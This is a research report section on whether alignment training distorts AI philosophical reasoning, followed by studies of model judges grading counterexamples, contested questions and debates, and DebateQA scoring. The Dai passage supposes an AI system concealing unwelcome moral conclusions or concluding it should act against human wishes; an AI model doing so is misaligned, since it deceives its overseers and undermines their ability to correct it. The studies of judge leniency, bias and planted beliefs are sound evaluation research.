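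### Can alignment training distort philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency and decision theory, makes a more pessimistic argument. He thinks the aim of alignment training, which is to make an AI system act on human values or intentions, may conflict with good philosophy.

His argument starts from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. Philosophers have not settled these questions, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about them. Some of the open positions imply that an AI system should not always serve humans. If there is an objective morality, it might sometimes require the system to act against human wishes. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after ideal reflection, an AI system's might differ from ours. A system that took these possibilities seriously could not be certain that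 it should be aligned with humans, so training that rewards such certainty would penalise sound reasoning.

Dai suggests that the system might come to deny that there are any objective moral truths, because that position is easiest to reconcile with serving humans. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might reach the unwelcome conclusion and hide it. In this report's terms, alignment training would act like a grader with an expected answer about metaethics. Dai assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, and he is unsure how much weight his argument deserves.

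*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, gives a reason to take that assumption seriously. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors survive, whether or not the beliefs were true, so we have little reason to trust them. These are arguments for drastically changing human values, and Dale and Saad argue that an approach to alignment is incomplete if it can't cope with them. Developers therefore have a good reason to make models resistant to such arguments, but a crude way of doing this could teach a model to rate the arguments as weak, whatever their merits.

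One reply to Dai is that a single system needn't do everything. One system could do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, while others follow instructions and leave the conclusions to people. The conflict might remain, though, because someone would still have to train and grade the research system. Another reply is that reliable conduct doesn't require certainty about its foundations. A nurse can be unsure whether morality is objective and still never steal from patients. Training that rewarded the conduct and left the model free to express doubts would put less pressure on its philosophical views. Carlsmith similarly thinks a system's values need to be good enough for the situations it will face, not for unlimited reflection.

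The closest experiment tests only part of this argument. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave like a character that avoids large gambles with money and other resources. They wrote twelve descriptions of this character and trained a separate version of each model on each one. They then checked whether the training affected how well two of Google's Gemma models rated LMCA critiques.

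| Rating error on LMCA | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (95% interval) | 0.355 (0.339 to 0.372) | 0.318 (0.301 to 0.335) |
| Twelve risk-averse versions | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.310 to 0.324 |
| Version with an unrelated character | 0.378 | 0.347 |

The risk-averse versions rated critiques about as well as the originals. The version with an unrelated character did somewhat worse on both models, so changing a model's character can damage its judgement. Nothing suggests that philosophical pressure caused the drop.

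The training may also have shifted some answers about decision theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, the small model Qwen3.5-9B originally gave the answer of evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, 63% of the time. The twelve risk-averse versions averaged 53%. But on a separate set of questions about one-boxing, the same versions favoured one box around 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the original. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, they look more like instability than a new philosophical position.

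Dhoot and colleagues were not testing Dai's claim, and caution about money would not obviously affect a model's metaethics. To test the claim directly, researchers could have a model rate critiques of the view that AI systems should defer to humans, along with equally good critiques on unrelated topics, before and after alignment training. If its ratings of good critiques fell only when the critiques were about deference, that would be evidence for the distortion Dai describes.

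## Philosophers and a language model judging counterexamples

A counterexample to a definition looks easier to grade than most of the critiques in LMCA. It is a single case that the definition gets wrong, so a grader only has to decide whether the case falls under the concept and whether the definition includes it. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. Returning it would pay the debt but wouldn't be just, so the definition fails. Philosophy students sometimes make a game of this, with one proposing a definition, another attacking it, and the first trying to repair it.

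In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and revise definitions. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One copy of a model invented a realistic case that the definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition to handle it, and the cycle repeated. In the self-play chains, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, did both jobs for ten rounds, six times per concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took random turns for 50 rounds per chain, for a total of 6,000 rounds.

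Opus 4.5 was also the judge. It counted a counterexample as valid if the case showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, and as invalid if the definition already handled the case or the case was confused or unrealistic. Drucker and Mahowald compared a sample of its verdicts with people's.

### Sixty counterexamples

The two authors and three philosophy graduate students, all at the University of Texas at Austin, rated 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of self-play. They rated them in shuffled order, without knowing which round each came from. On average they judged 32% valid, while Opus judged 60% of the same set valid. Comparing each person's verdicts with Opus's gives 300 pairs of verdicts.

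| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 84 | 12 |
| Human rejects | 96 | 108 |

In 96 of the 108 disagreements, the human rejected the counterexample and Opus accepted it.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.27 between pairs of humans (range 0.10 to 0.38) and 0.33 between individual humans and Opus (range 0.23 to 0.46). By this measure, Opus agreed with the raters slightly better than they agreed with each other. Drucker and Mahowald conclude that the ratings contain a real signal and that Opus is good enough to judge the rest. But Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the average rater, so its kappa is weak evidence that its acceptance rates are right.

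The published figures also reveal how many counterexamples each rater accepted, because only one set of whole numbers fits all of them.

| | Accepted, out of 60 | Of these, Opus also accepted | Kappa with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 12 | 11 | 0.23 |
| Rater 2 | 25 | 21 | 0.39 |
| Rater 3 | 13 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Rater 4 | 23 | 19 | 0.33 |
| Rater 5 | 23 | 21 | 0.46 |
| Majority of the five | 17 | 17 | 0.42 |

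Opus accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples, including all 17 that most raters accepted. Most raters rejected the other 19. Two graders who accept 17 and 36 of the same 60 items must disagree on at least 19, so their kappa can't exceed 0.42. Opus and the majority therefore agreed as much as they could, given how many more counterexamples Opus accepted. The raters' standards also differed, and the most generous rater accepted twice as many as the strictest, but all five were stricter than Opus.

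### Is make-believe a game?

Drucker's first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player, who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game, and all the raters accepted it. A later counterexample described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. It works only if the children are playing a game and the repaired definition excludes them. Four of the five raters rejected it, saying that make-believe without rules is not a game, while the fifth conceded that it plausibly is. Opus accepted it, saying that make-believe is "widely recognized as a type of game", and cited developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

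Opus's answer overstated how much the psychologists support it. In *Play and its role in the mental development of the child*, Vygotsky (1966) treats make-believe as a game but denies that it can lack rules. A girl who pretends to be her doll's mother has to behave as a mother would, even though nobody set the rules in advance. If he is right, a definition that only requires rules already covers make-believe, and the counterexample fails. Jean Piaget's classification doesn't settle the matter either. *Conceptual Review of Play* calls his category for make-believe "symbolic play" and keeps "games" for play with rules, whereas *To Develop the Sense of Activity Through Play in Children With Autism*, by del Toro Alonso and Jiménez-Astudillo, calls it "symbolic games". Piaget wrote in French and Vygotsky in Russian, and both languages use one word for "play" and "game", so the difference may come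 from the translators.

Game theorists study strategic choice and use "game" as a technical term, so philosophers of games would have been better people to ask about children's play. Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Nguyen explains in *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play* that Suits thought Cops and Robbers met this definition. On Suits's account, the children are trying to keep a story going for as long as possible, much as two people might try to keep a ping-pong rally going. Nguyen thinks this misdescribes make-believe, but he still counts playing house as a game, though of a different kind. Tillman (2025) defends Suits against Nguyen in *Suits on make-believe games*, while *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

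Opus therefore had some expert support for the claim that make-believe can be a game. It had less support for counting make-believe without rules as a game, because Suits's players have to follow the conventions of the genre and keep the story consistent. The four raters may well be right, but they had to take a side on a small contested question, as did the LMCA raters who scored the critique about freedom.

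### "You left the milk out again"

The raters split over a definition of accusing, "to say someone did something wrong". The counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it. One rejected it, thinking that the mother was making an accusation and that the definition covered it. The last rater found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. The mother arguably does the first, but she doesn't explicitly say that leaving the milk out was wrong.

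According to Fritz (2005), a typical accuser asserts that someone did something, and takes it for granted that the action was bad and that the person was responsible for it. Someone who instead takes the action for granted and states that it was bad is criticising or blaming. On this account, the mother is making an accusation. The definition correctly includes her on the first reading and wrongly excludes her on the second. Raters who agree about the mother could therefore still give different verdicts if they read the definition differently. Differences of interpretation were also the main source of persistent disagreement among the LMCA raters.

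Raters can also agree that a counterexample is valid while disagreeing about both the case and the definition. Suppose one rater thinks the mother is making an accusation that the definition excludes, and another thinks she is only complaining but that the definition includes her. Both would mark the counterexample as valid. The published kappas use only two categories, valid and invalid, so this would count as agreement.

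### Why Opus accepted more

Leniency is the simplest explanation. Opus accepted a counterexample 88% of the time when a human accepted it and 47% of the time when a human rejected it. *Beyond Consensus* calls this pattern, in which judges recognise good outputs well but reject bad ones poorly, an "agreeableness bias". *OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged whether an AI agent had completed a computer task and the true outcome was known. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The ratio for Opus is eight to one, but it counts disagreements with people's opinions, which may be wrong.

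Opus also wrote all 60 counterexamples, so it may have favoured its own work. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a statistical model that separates this from leniency. In simplified form,

judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ × own

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 if it didn't. Leniency is δ and self-preference is γ. In the human check, "own" is always 1, so the data determine only the sum δ + γ, and any split between the two fits equally well. If the raters had also graded counterexamples from the mixed chains, Drucker and Mahowald could have estimated them separately. Self-preference might even have worked in the other direction, because after the first round Opus had also written the definitions under attack.

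The make-believe case suggests a third explanation, deference to authority. But Drucker and Mahowald report only that Opus "sometimes" cites outside authorities, and its written reasons may not have caused its verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges were more likely to favour a response labelled as an expert's, yet their explanations almost never mentioned the label. So authority can apparently influence a judge that doesn't cite it, and a judge could presumably also cite authorities for a verdict it would have reached anyway.

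*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives a clearer case of deference. A judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the run because a false note in its instructions came from an "expert". Opus had no such note and brought up experts itself. This wasn't entirely wrong, because how people use the word "game" is evidence about what it means, even though the LMCA rubric gives a critique no credit for appealing to authority.

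In these three explanations, the human verdicts are the standard, but the raters might share an expectation of their own. Four of the five work in philosophy, and all are at one university. Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher’s concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020) quotes a study by Starmans and Friedman on Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that many philosophers say isn't knowledge. Laypeople and academics in other fields attributed knowledge in some of these cases where philosophers didn't. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* (2020) replies that this shows at most that philosophical reflection is fallible, not that philosophers have adopted an esoteric concept. Either way, a panel of philosophers could share a mistake, and "to know" was one of the 20 concepts.

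The raters may also tend to read definitions charitably. One definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and the counterexample described a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. The human raters and Opus all rejected it, because two miles can be close in the countryside. That seems right, but someone who reads every definition this generously will reject a lot of counterexamples. One rater accepted 12 and another 25, so they didn't share a single standard, but they could all still be stricter about counterexamples than people outside philosophy. Asking laypeople to rate the same 60 counterexamples would test this.

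### The results that depend on Opus

No human checked the study's remaining verdicts. Opus accepted 36% of counterexamples in self-play and 21% in the mixed chains. In self-play, its acceptance rate fell from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% in the last five rounds, and in the mixed chains it fell from 48% to 9%. Because Opus accepted counterexamples more readily than the raters did, Drucker and Mahowald suggest treating these rates as upper bounds on how often people would accept the counterexamples.

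*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a way to correct such rates for a judge's known errors. If people would accept a share θ of the items, the judge's expected acceptance rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where q₁ is the judge's acceptance rate on items that people accept, and 1 − q₀ is its acceptance rate on items that people reject. In the human check these were 0.88 and 0.47. With those values, Opus should accept 47% of counterexamples even if people would accept none. Its actual rates of 36%, 21% and 9% are all lower, so it must have rejected bad counterexamples much more reliably elsewhere than it did in the 60 that people checked.

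*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy is uneven in this way. The rates may still be upper bounds, but a check of early self-play rounds can't establish that for round 50 of a mixed chain. If by then Opus accepted no bad counterexamples and only a third of the good ones, a rate of 9% would mean that people would accept 27%. This is plausible because definitions in the mixed chains grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and a case is harder to check against a long list of conditions and exceptions.

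In self-play, Opus accepted 35% of counterexamples when it could see the earlier rounds of a chain and 36% when it couldn't. Opus wrote and judged the counterexamples in both conditions, so leniency and self-preference should affect both rates about equally. The gap between self-play and the mixed chains is harder to interpret. Drucker and Mahowald think Opus probably wrote better counterexamples because it was more capable, but a preference for its own work would produce the same gap.

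The share of counterexamples judged valid varies widely between concepts, from 55% for "neighbour" to 12% for "mistake", but is similar across independent chains for the same concept. Drucker and Mahowald take this consistency as a sign that some definitions really are harder to attack. But Opus judged every chain. If it classifies a broad range of activities as games, it will do so in all six chains about games, and the results will be consistent whether or not those classifications are right.

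Their main conclusion is that the definitions became longer without becoming better. The length is easy to check, but the evidence about quality is Opus's rating of each definition's accuracy, which rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. If Opus rated the early definitions too leniently, its ratings had little room to rise. However, model judges often favour longer text, which should have raised the later scores, so the lack of any further rise is some evidence that the definitions did not improve. The human check suggests that unnecessary repairs may be the reason. The repairing model had instructions to revise the definition after each counterexample, but most of the raters thought that 43 of the 60 they saw were invalid, so by their standard most of those repairs were not needed.

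## Model judges on questions that divide people

Opus 4.5 had to settle small disputes, such as whether make-believe is a game. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on questions that divide people more openly, from vegetarianism to the existence of parallel universes. They wanted to see whether a model that avoids taking sides when asked its opinion also avoids it when judging arguments. AI companies increasingly train models on the verdicts of model judges, so a judge's leaning could affect those models even if it never shows in the judge's own answers.

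### The No-Consensus Benchmark

The researchers, all at Meta, assembled 905 questions from ten datasets. Each question has two opposing answers.

| Kind of disagreement | Datasets (number of questions) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Scruples Anecdotes (100), MoCa moral stories (43) | Was I wrong not to like my Valentine's gift? |
| Causal ambiguity | MoCa causal stories (78) | Did a father who was late for school pick-up cause his son's injury in a neighbour's car? |
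| Inference from language | Alpha NLI (100) | Which of two events better explains how a story ended? |
| Subjective topics | Written for the benchmark (100) | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Known unknowns | KUQ (84) | Are there parallel universes? |
| Controversial questions | ProCon (100), ConflictingQA (100) | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
| Cultural and social norms | Social Chemistry (100), NormAd (100) | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

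Where they had data on how people voted, Radharapu and colleagues generally kept a question only if neither answer had more than 70% of the votes. They describe such questions as having high entropy, which for a share p of the votes is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.88 for a 70–30 split, so the rule lets in questions on which people lean clearly one way. For datasets without votes, the researchers relied on the original label or their own judgement, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about whether the Adam and Eve question belongs.

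The researchers tested five models, all now out of date, in three roles. As an answerer, a model could choose either side or a neutral option such as "debatable". As a judge, it assessed two short texts, one for each side, which another copy of the same model had written. A further copy acted as a critic to stop the texts from conceding anything to the other side. A pointwise judge scored each text from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. A pairwise judge saw both texts and could declare a tie. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds, and a third picked the winner or declared a tie.

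### Neutral answers, partisan verdicts

Averaging the published figures over the ten datasets, with equal weight for each, gives these percentages of neutral outcomes.

| | Answering | Pointwise judging | Judging a debate | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 36 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | 23 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | 62 | 0.4 |
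| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 38 | 13 |

All five models were far less neutral when judging pairwise comparisons than when answering questions. The gap was greatest on known unknowns, where the models answered neutrally 80% to 100% of the time but declared a tie in at most 11% of comparisons. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that efforts to make models balanced may have produced only "a facade of neutrality".

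Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions. Haiku was as neutral in pointwise judging as in answering, and Llama was nearly as neutral after a debate. On the questions about how a story ended, Haiku answered neutrally only 17% of the time but gave the two texts equal scores 82% of the time.

Much of the neutrality in answering also came from offering a neutral option. The researchers asked GPT-4o the questions from nine of the datasets again, this time as open questions without that option, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Its average neutrality fell from 71% to 38%, only 6 points above the 32% of the time that its pointwise scores tied on the same datasets. This may be the fairest comparison between answering and judging, because a pointwise judge has no neutral option either. GPT-4o was still much less neutral in pairwise judging, where it could declare a tie but did so only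 11% of the time.

Other models also take sides when pressed. *MillStone* (2025) asked nine models to take a stance on controversial issues, and nearly all of them took the same stance on about a quarter of the issues. Unlike the others, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take one.

Ties in pointwise judging are hard to interpret. The judges gave most texts high scores, and the winning text beat the losing one by an average of only 1.13 points. A judge that picked 7, 8 or 9 at random would tie a third of the time, close to the rate for four of the five models. Equal scores may therefore reflect a coarse scale, and a one-point difference may mean very little.

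Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with human votes, on the datasets that had them. The more consistently a judge took one side, the less its verdicts resembled the divided votes. This is true almost by definition, and it would apply to a single person too. Someone who judges the same question three times will probably give the same verdict each time, so a population's divided opinions are visible only across many judges.

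More recent evidence suggests that using many models might not reproduce those divisions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* had 26 models, including Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, score Thai bar exam answers that had split three human examiners into one strict marker and two generous ones. The models didn't split the same way. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, which came closest to the strict examiner, didn't consistently score in that examiner's range. This counts in the models' favor if the strict examiner was wrong, but if the law was open to both readings, a panel of models would have hidden one of them.

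### Better writing or a favoured conclusion

A judge that takes a side may favour that side's conclusion, or that side's text may have been better. The neutrality figures can't distinguish these explanations, because they record how often a judge picked a winner but not which side won. A judge that always chose the first text it saw would have a neutrality of zero without favouring either side. The researchers varied the order of the texts, which stops such a habit from helping one side overall, but each of those verdicts would still count as taking a stance.

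In one published example, GPT-4o answered that vegetarianism is a personal decision with compelling arguments on both sides. As a pairwise judge, it preferred the text in favour of vegetarianism in all three rounds, and as a pointwise judge, it gave that text 8 and the opposing text 7 every time. It is hard to tell whether these results reflect a hidden leaning towards vegetarianism, because the winning text cited the American Dietetic Association and a United Nations figure for livestock emissions, while the losing text cited no sources. GPT-4o mentioned these sources in its explanations. In one round, it also criticised the losing text for arguing for a balanced diet instead of answering the question directly.

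A grader with no opinion about meat could easily have given the same marks. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models give signs of credibility more weight than people do when judging whether an argument would change someone's mind. A preference for cited sources can therefore be an expected answer about the form an argument should take. GPT-4o also criticised both texts for lacking balance, although the instructions for writing them had ruled out concessions.

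A leaning could also have come from the texts, since GPT-4o wrote both. If it found more evidence for the side it favored, even an impartial judge's decisions would reflect that leaning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for their own stances. They identified four models' stances on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and had the models debate both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their own stance.

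GPT-5-chat then rated pairs of arguments, without being told which was which. In each pair, one model had written both an argument for its own stance and an argument against it. GPT-5-chat usually rated the arguments against the writer's stance as clearer and more relevant, even though the side that matched the writer's stance had won more debates.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate text, while sincere arguments persuade better. Another explanation is that the debate judge shared the debaters' opinions. *MillStone* found that models often take the same side. A judge that rewarded its own view would therefore also tend to reward the debater's. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers did not measure Haiku's stances. They also used different judges for the debates and the paired arguments, which may explain part of the contrast.

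### One-word answers

As a control, Radharapu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge bare answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of the texts. If GPT-4o simply preferred one conclusion, it could still have chosen that answer. The table gives the percentage of neutral outcomes.

| Dataset | GPT-4o answering | Pairwise judging, one-word answers | Pairwise judging, full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective topics | 97 | 99 | 22 |
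| Scruples Anecdotes | 73 | 99 | 11 |
| ProCon | 94 | 98 | 18 |
| Social Chemistry | 78 | 97 | 2 |
| MoCa moral stories | 84 | 96 | 39 |
| Known unknowns | 80 | 84 | 2 |
| ConflictingQA | 85 | 77 | 3 |
| MoCa causal stories | 22 | 32 | 2 |
| Alpha NLI | 26 | 7 | 2 |

On seven of the nine datasets, GPT-4o mostly declared a tie when it compared answers without arguments. It took sides on the other two, the causal stories and Alpha NLI, as it had when answering the questions itself. So GPT-4o was about as neutral when judging bare answers as when answering, and the arguments led it to pick winners.

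This is evidence against the simplest kind of conformity, in which a judge adds a fixed bonus for a favoured conclusion. In the toy formula from the first section, 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × conformity, an answer with zero quality would score 0.36 with conformity of 0.9 and 0.08 with conformity of 0.2. That difference of 0.28 should have decided many comparisons between "yes" and "no".

But conformity may work by changing how a judge reads an argument. Edwards proposed that people accept congenial arguments at face value and scrutinise the others, and a bare "yes" contains nothing to scrutinise. A formula for this kind of bias might be

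score = quality × (0.6 + 0.4 × conformity)

If both answers have a quality of zero, both score zero and the result is a tie. At a quality of 0.8, the favoured text scores 0.77 and the other 0.54. A judge like this would therefore pass the one-word test but still mark down half the essays it graded.

The pointwise version of the control is weaker still. GPT-4o gave the lowest possible score, 1, to 576 of the 600 bare answers on subjective topics, and 2 to the other 24. Two scores drawn at random from that pile would match with probability

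0.96² + 0.04² = 0.92

and the observed share of ties was 92%. On Alpha NLI, where the scores were more spread out, the same calculation gives 35% and the observed share was 33%. The ties therefore tell us little beyond the fact that GPT-4o considered one-word answers unhelpful, which is what its instructions asked it to assess. Nor did the researchers run the control on the other four models, including the two Llama models that almost never declared a tie.

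A better control would keep the arguments and change only which side they support. Deans-Browne and Singmann did this with people by rearranging the same sentences to lead to opposite conclusions. None of the experiments with model judges described here did this. An easier alternative would be to have several authors write for each side, ask the judge for its own stance first, and check whether that stance predicts which side wins, regardless of who wrote the texts.

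### Speeches on the same side

Another approach is to keep the conclusion fixed and vary the quality of the argument. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with people on 631 opening speeches for debates on 76 controversial topics, such as whether to exploit genetic engineering further. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments people had written. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of the topic. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions.

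To compare models with individual people, the researchers took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater in each pair with a model, and recalculated kappa. Some models agreed with the remaining rater at least as well as the replaced rater had. The researchers also checked whether each model ranked the speeches in the same order as the fifteen raters' average scores. Larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did poorly for its size and reputation.

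The two measures sometimes ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 70B but ranked the speeches less accurately. Kappa is higher when a model uses the scale as people do, and the stronger models were harsher than people. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, much as the raters did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points below the raters' average for those speeches. Opus 4.5 was lenient towards counterexamples, but these results show that model judges can also be harsh.

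The harshness doesn't look like a bias against certain conclusions. All the speeches on a topic support the same side, so a judge biased against genetic engineering would have marked down the human speeches as well as the automatic ones. For the same reason, the good rankings can't show that model judges are fair between opposing sides. Sternlicht and colleagues varied writing quality while holding the conclusion constant, and Radharapu and colleagues varied the conclusion without an independent measure of quality. A study would need to vary both writing quality and the conclusion to tell how much each contributes.

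Researchers could use the existing speeches for a partial test by asking each model whether it supports the 76 motions and comparing its scores with the human averages. If a model was harsher than people mainly on speeches for motions it opposed, conformity would be a likely explanation. People's own opinions would complicate the comparison, because the human averages may also favour popular motions.

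Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches on the same topics. The five best judges, one from each model family, all rated these above the speeches by human experts. Both sets of speeches argued the same sides, so a bias towards certain conclusions can't explain this result, but the form of the speeches might. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so it isn't clear whether people would have agreed with the judges. If the arguments for one side of a contested question were more tidily written, judges like these could favour that side even without a bias towards its position.

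It may also be wrong to assume that model judges usually pick the stronger argument. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier researchers had classified as strong or weak, and the models' ratings did not reliably match that classification. In a later study in the series, all the models rated the same arguments for and against a proposal, but for most models the gap between the two ratings varied a great deal. That makes it harder to explain their verdicts by argument quality alone, though the original classification may also be imperfect.

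### Keeping a first opinion

Radharapu and colleagues also had each model judge debates between other models. Each judge's share of ties hardly changed with the debaters, and they conclude that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the transcript is. But a stable share of ties doesn't show this, because a judge can reverse its verdicts and still declare as many ties. Suppose a judge supports "yes" on 80 of 100 questions after one pair of debaters, supports "no" on the same 80 after another pair, and declares ties on the rest. Its share of ties is 20% both times, although it reversed every other verdict. The researchers also instructed judges to say which answer was most likely to be correct, which invited them to decide the question itself as well as grade the arguments.

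In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, a model judge heard each question debated many times, with different models on each side. It chose the same stance in 84.5% of repeats when the debaters spoke simultaneously and 85.9% when they took turns. If these figures are the share of verdicts for the stance the judge chose more often on each question, random choices would have produced about 58% and 61%, so the judge was more consistent than chance. Carro and colleagues attribute this consistency largely to the judge's prior beliefs. However, some of the moral questions had a fairly obvious answer, and a fair judge would also keep choosing a side that was easier to defend.

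Keeping an opinion is not always a fault, either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that courts need judges who can be persuaded, but not by whoever spoke last or most smoothly. It is hard to say how often a good judge would change sides on a contested question, because nobody knows which changes would be improvements.

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The researchers told some model judges a general truth about the topic and others a falsehood, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges with opposite beliefs then read the same debates,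 the crossed design recommended in earlier sections. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told the truth | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told a falsehood | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2, told a falsehood | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told a falsehood | 3.5 | 20.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief it had been given, even though every debate included a case for the truth. GPT-5.2 also became less accurate when it started with a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but still gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time. The two groups of Claude judges read identical transcripts, so the difference between them must come from the beliefs they were given.

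Human judges did better, with debate raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, even though about half of them started with a mistaken general belief. Unlike the people, the models had been given their beliefs as instructions, so a model that keeps such a belief may be following its instructions rather than misjudging the arguments. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These models had less room to improve because they started with far more correct answers than the people did.

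The same method could work for essays on free will, if researchers asked judges to grade the quality of the arguments rather than whether the answer was correct. They could give copies of a judge model opposite beliefs about free will, tell every copy to ignore those beliefs when grading, and have them all score the same essays. The researchers could then check whether the scores followed the beliefs, without needing to know whether humans have free will.

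## Benchmarks that treat balance as the right answer

A grader who favours neither side of a dispute can still expect a particular answer. Many people think a good answer to a disputed question presents every side and doesn't choose between them. The No-Consensus Benchmark treated neutrality as the desired outcome, and several other tests of language models have similar scoring rules. This can be sensible for political questions, but in philosophy it can give a good argument a lower score than a summary.

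### How DebateQA scores an answer

In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether governments should provide a universal basic income. They think a good answer should say that the question is debatable and cover diverse perspectives, and they score the two separately.

To score coverage, the researchers needed a list of perspectives for each question. They searched web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .gov and .edu, and kept three to five relevant documents per question. GPT-4 extracted points of view from the documents and expanded each into an explanation of up to 300 words. A point of view and its explanation together form a "partial answer". Three annotators checked every partial answer, and the researchers dropped the 767 that at least two annotators found substandard. This left 10,873, or about 3.7 per question.

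The partial answers serve as reference answers. A small language model reads the response, followed by the words "Please restate", and the researchers calculate how well it would predict each partial answer as the text that comes next. For a partial answer with N tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(yᵢ | response, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 5 means it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, because a partial answer is easier to predict if the response already contains its content. The Perspective Diversity score combines the perplexities of all the partial answers to a question. The published formula adds them up, but the published scores must be averages. With an average of 3.7 partial answers per question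 and a perplexity of at least 1 for each, the sums would average at least 3.7, and GPT-4o's score is 3.07.

To score Dispute Awareness, another language model returns 1 if the response explicitly says the question is debatable or controversial, and 0 otherwise. It is instructed to ignore everything else about the response, "e.g., quality, truthfulness".

Xu and colleagues tested twelve models, all now out of date. These are seven of them.

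| | Average length (tokens) | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Dispute Awareness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 0.945 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 | 0.937 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 0.856 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 0.792 |

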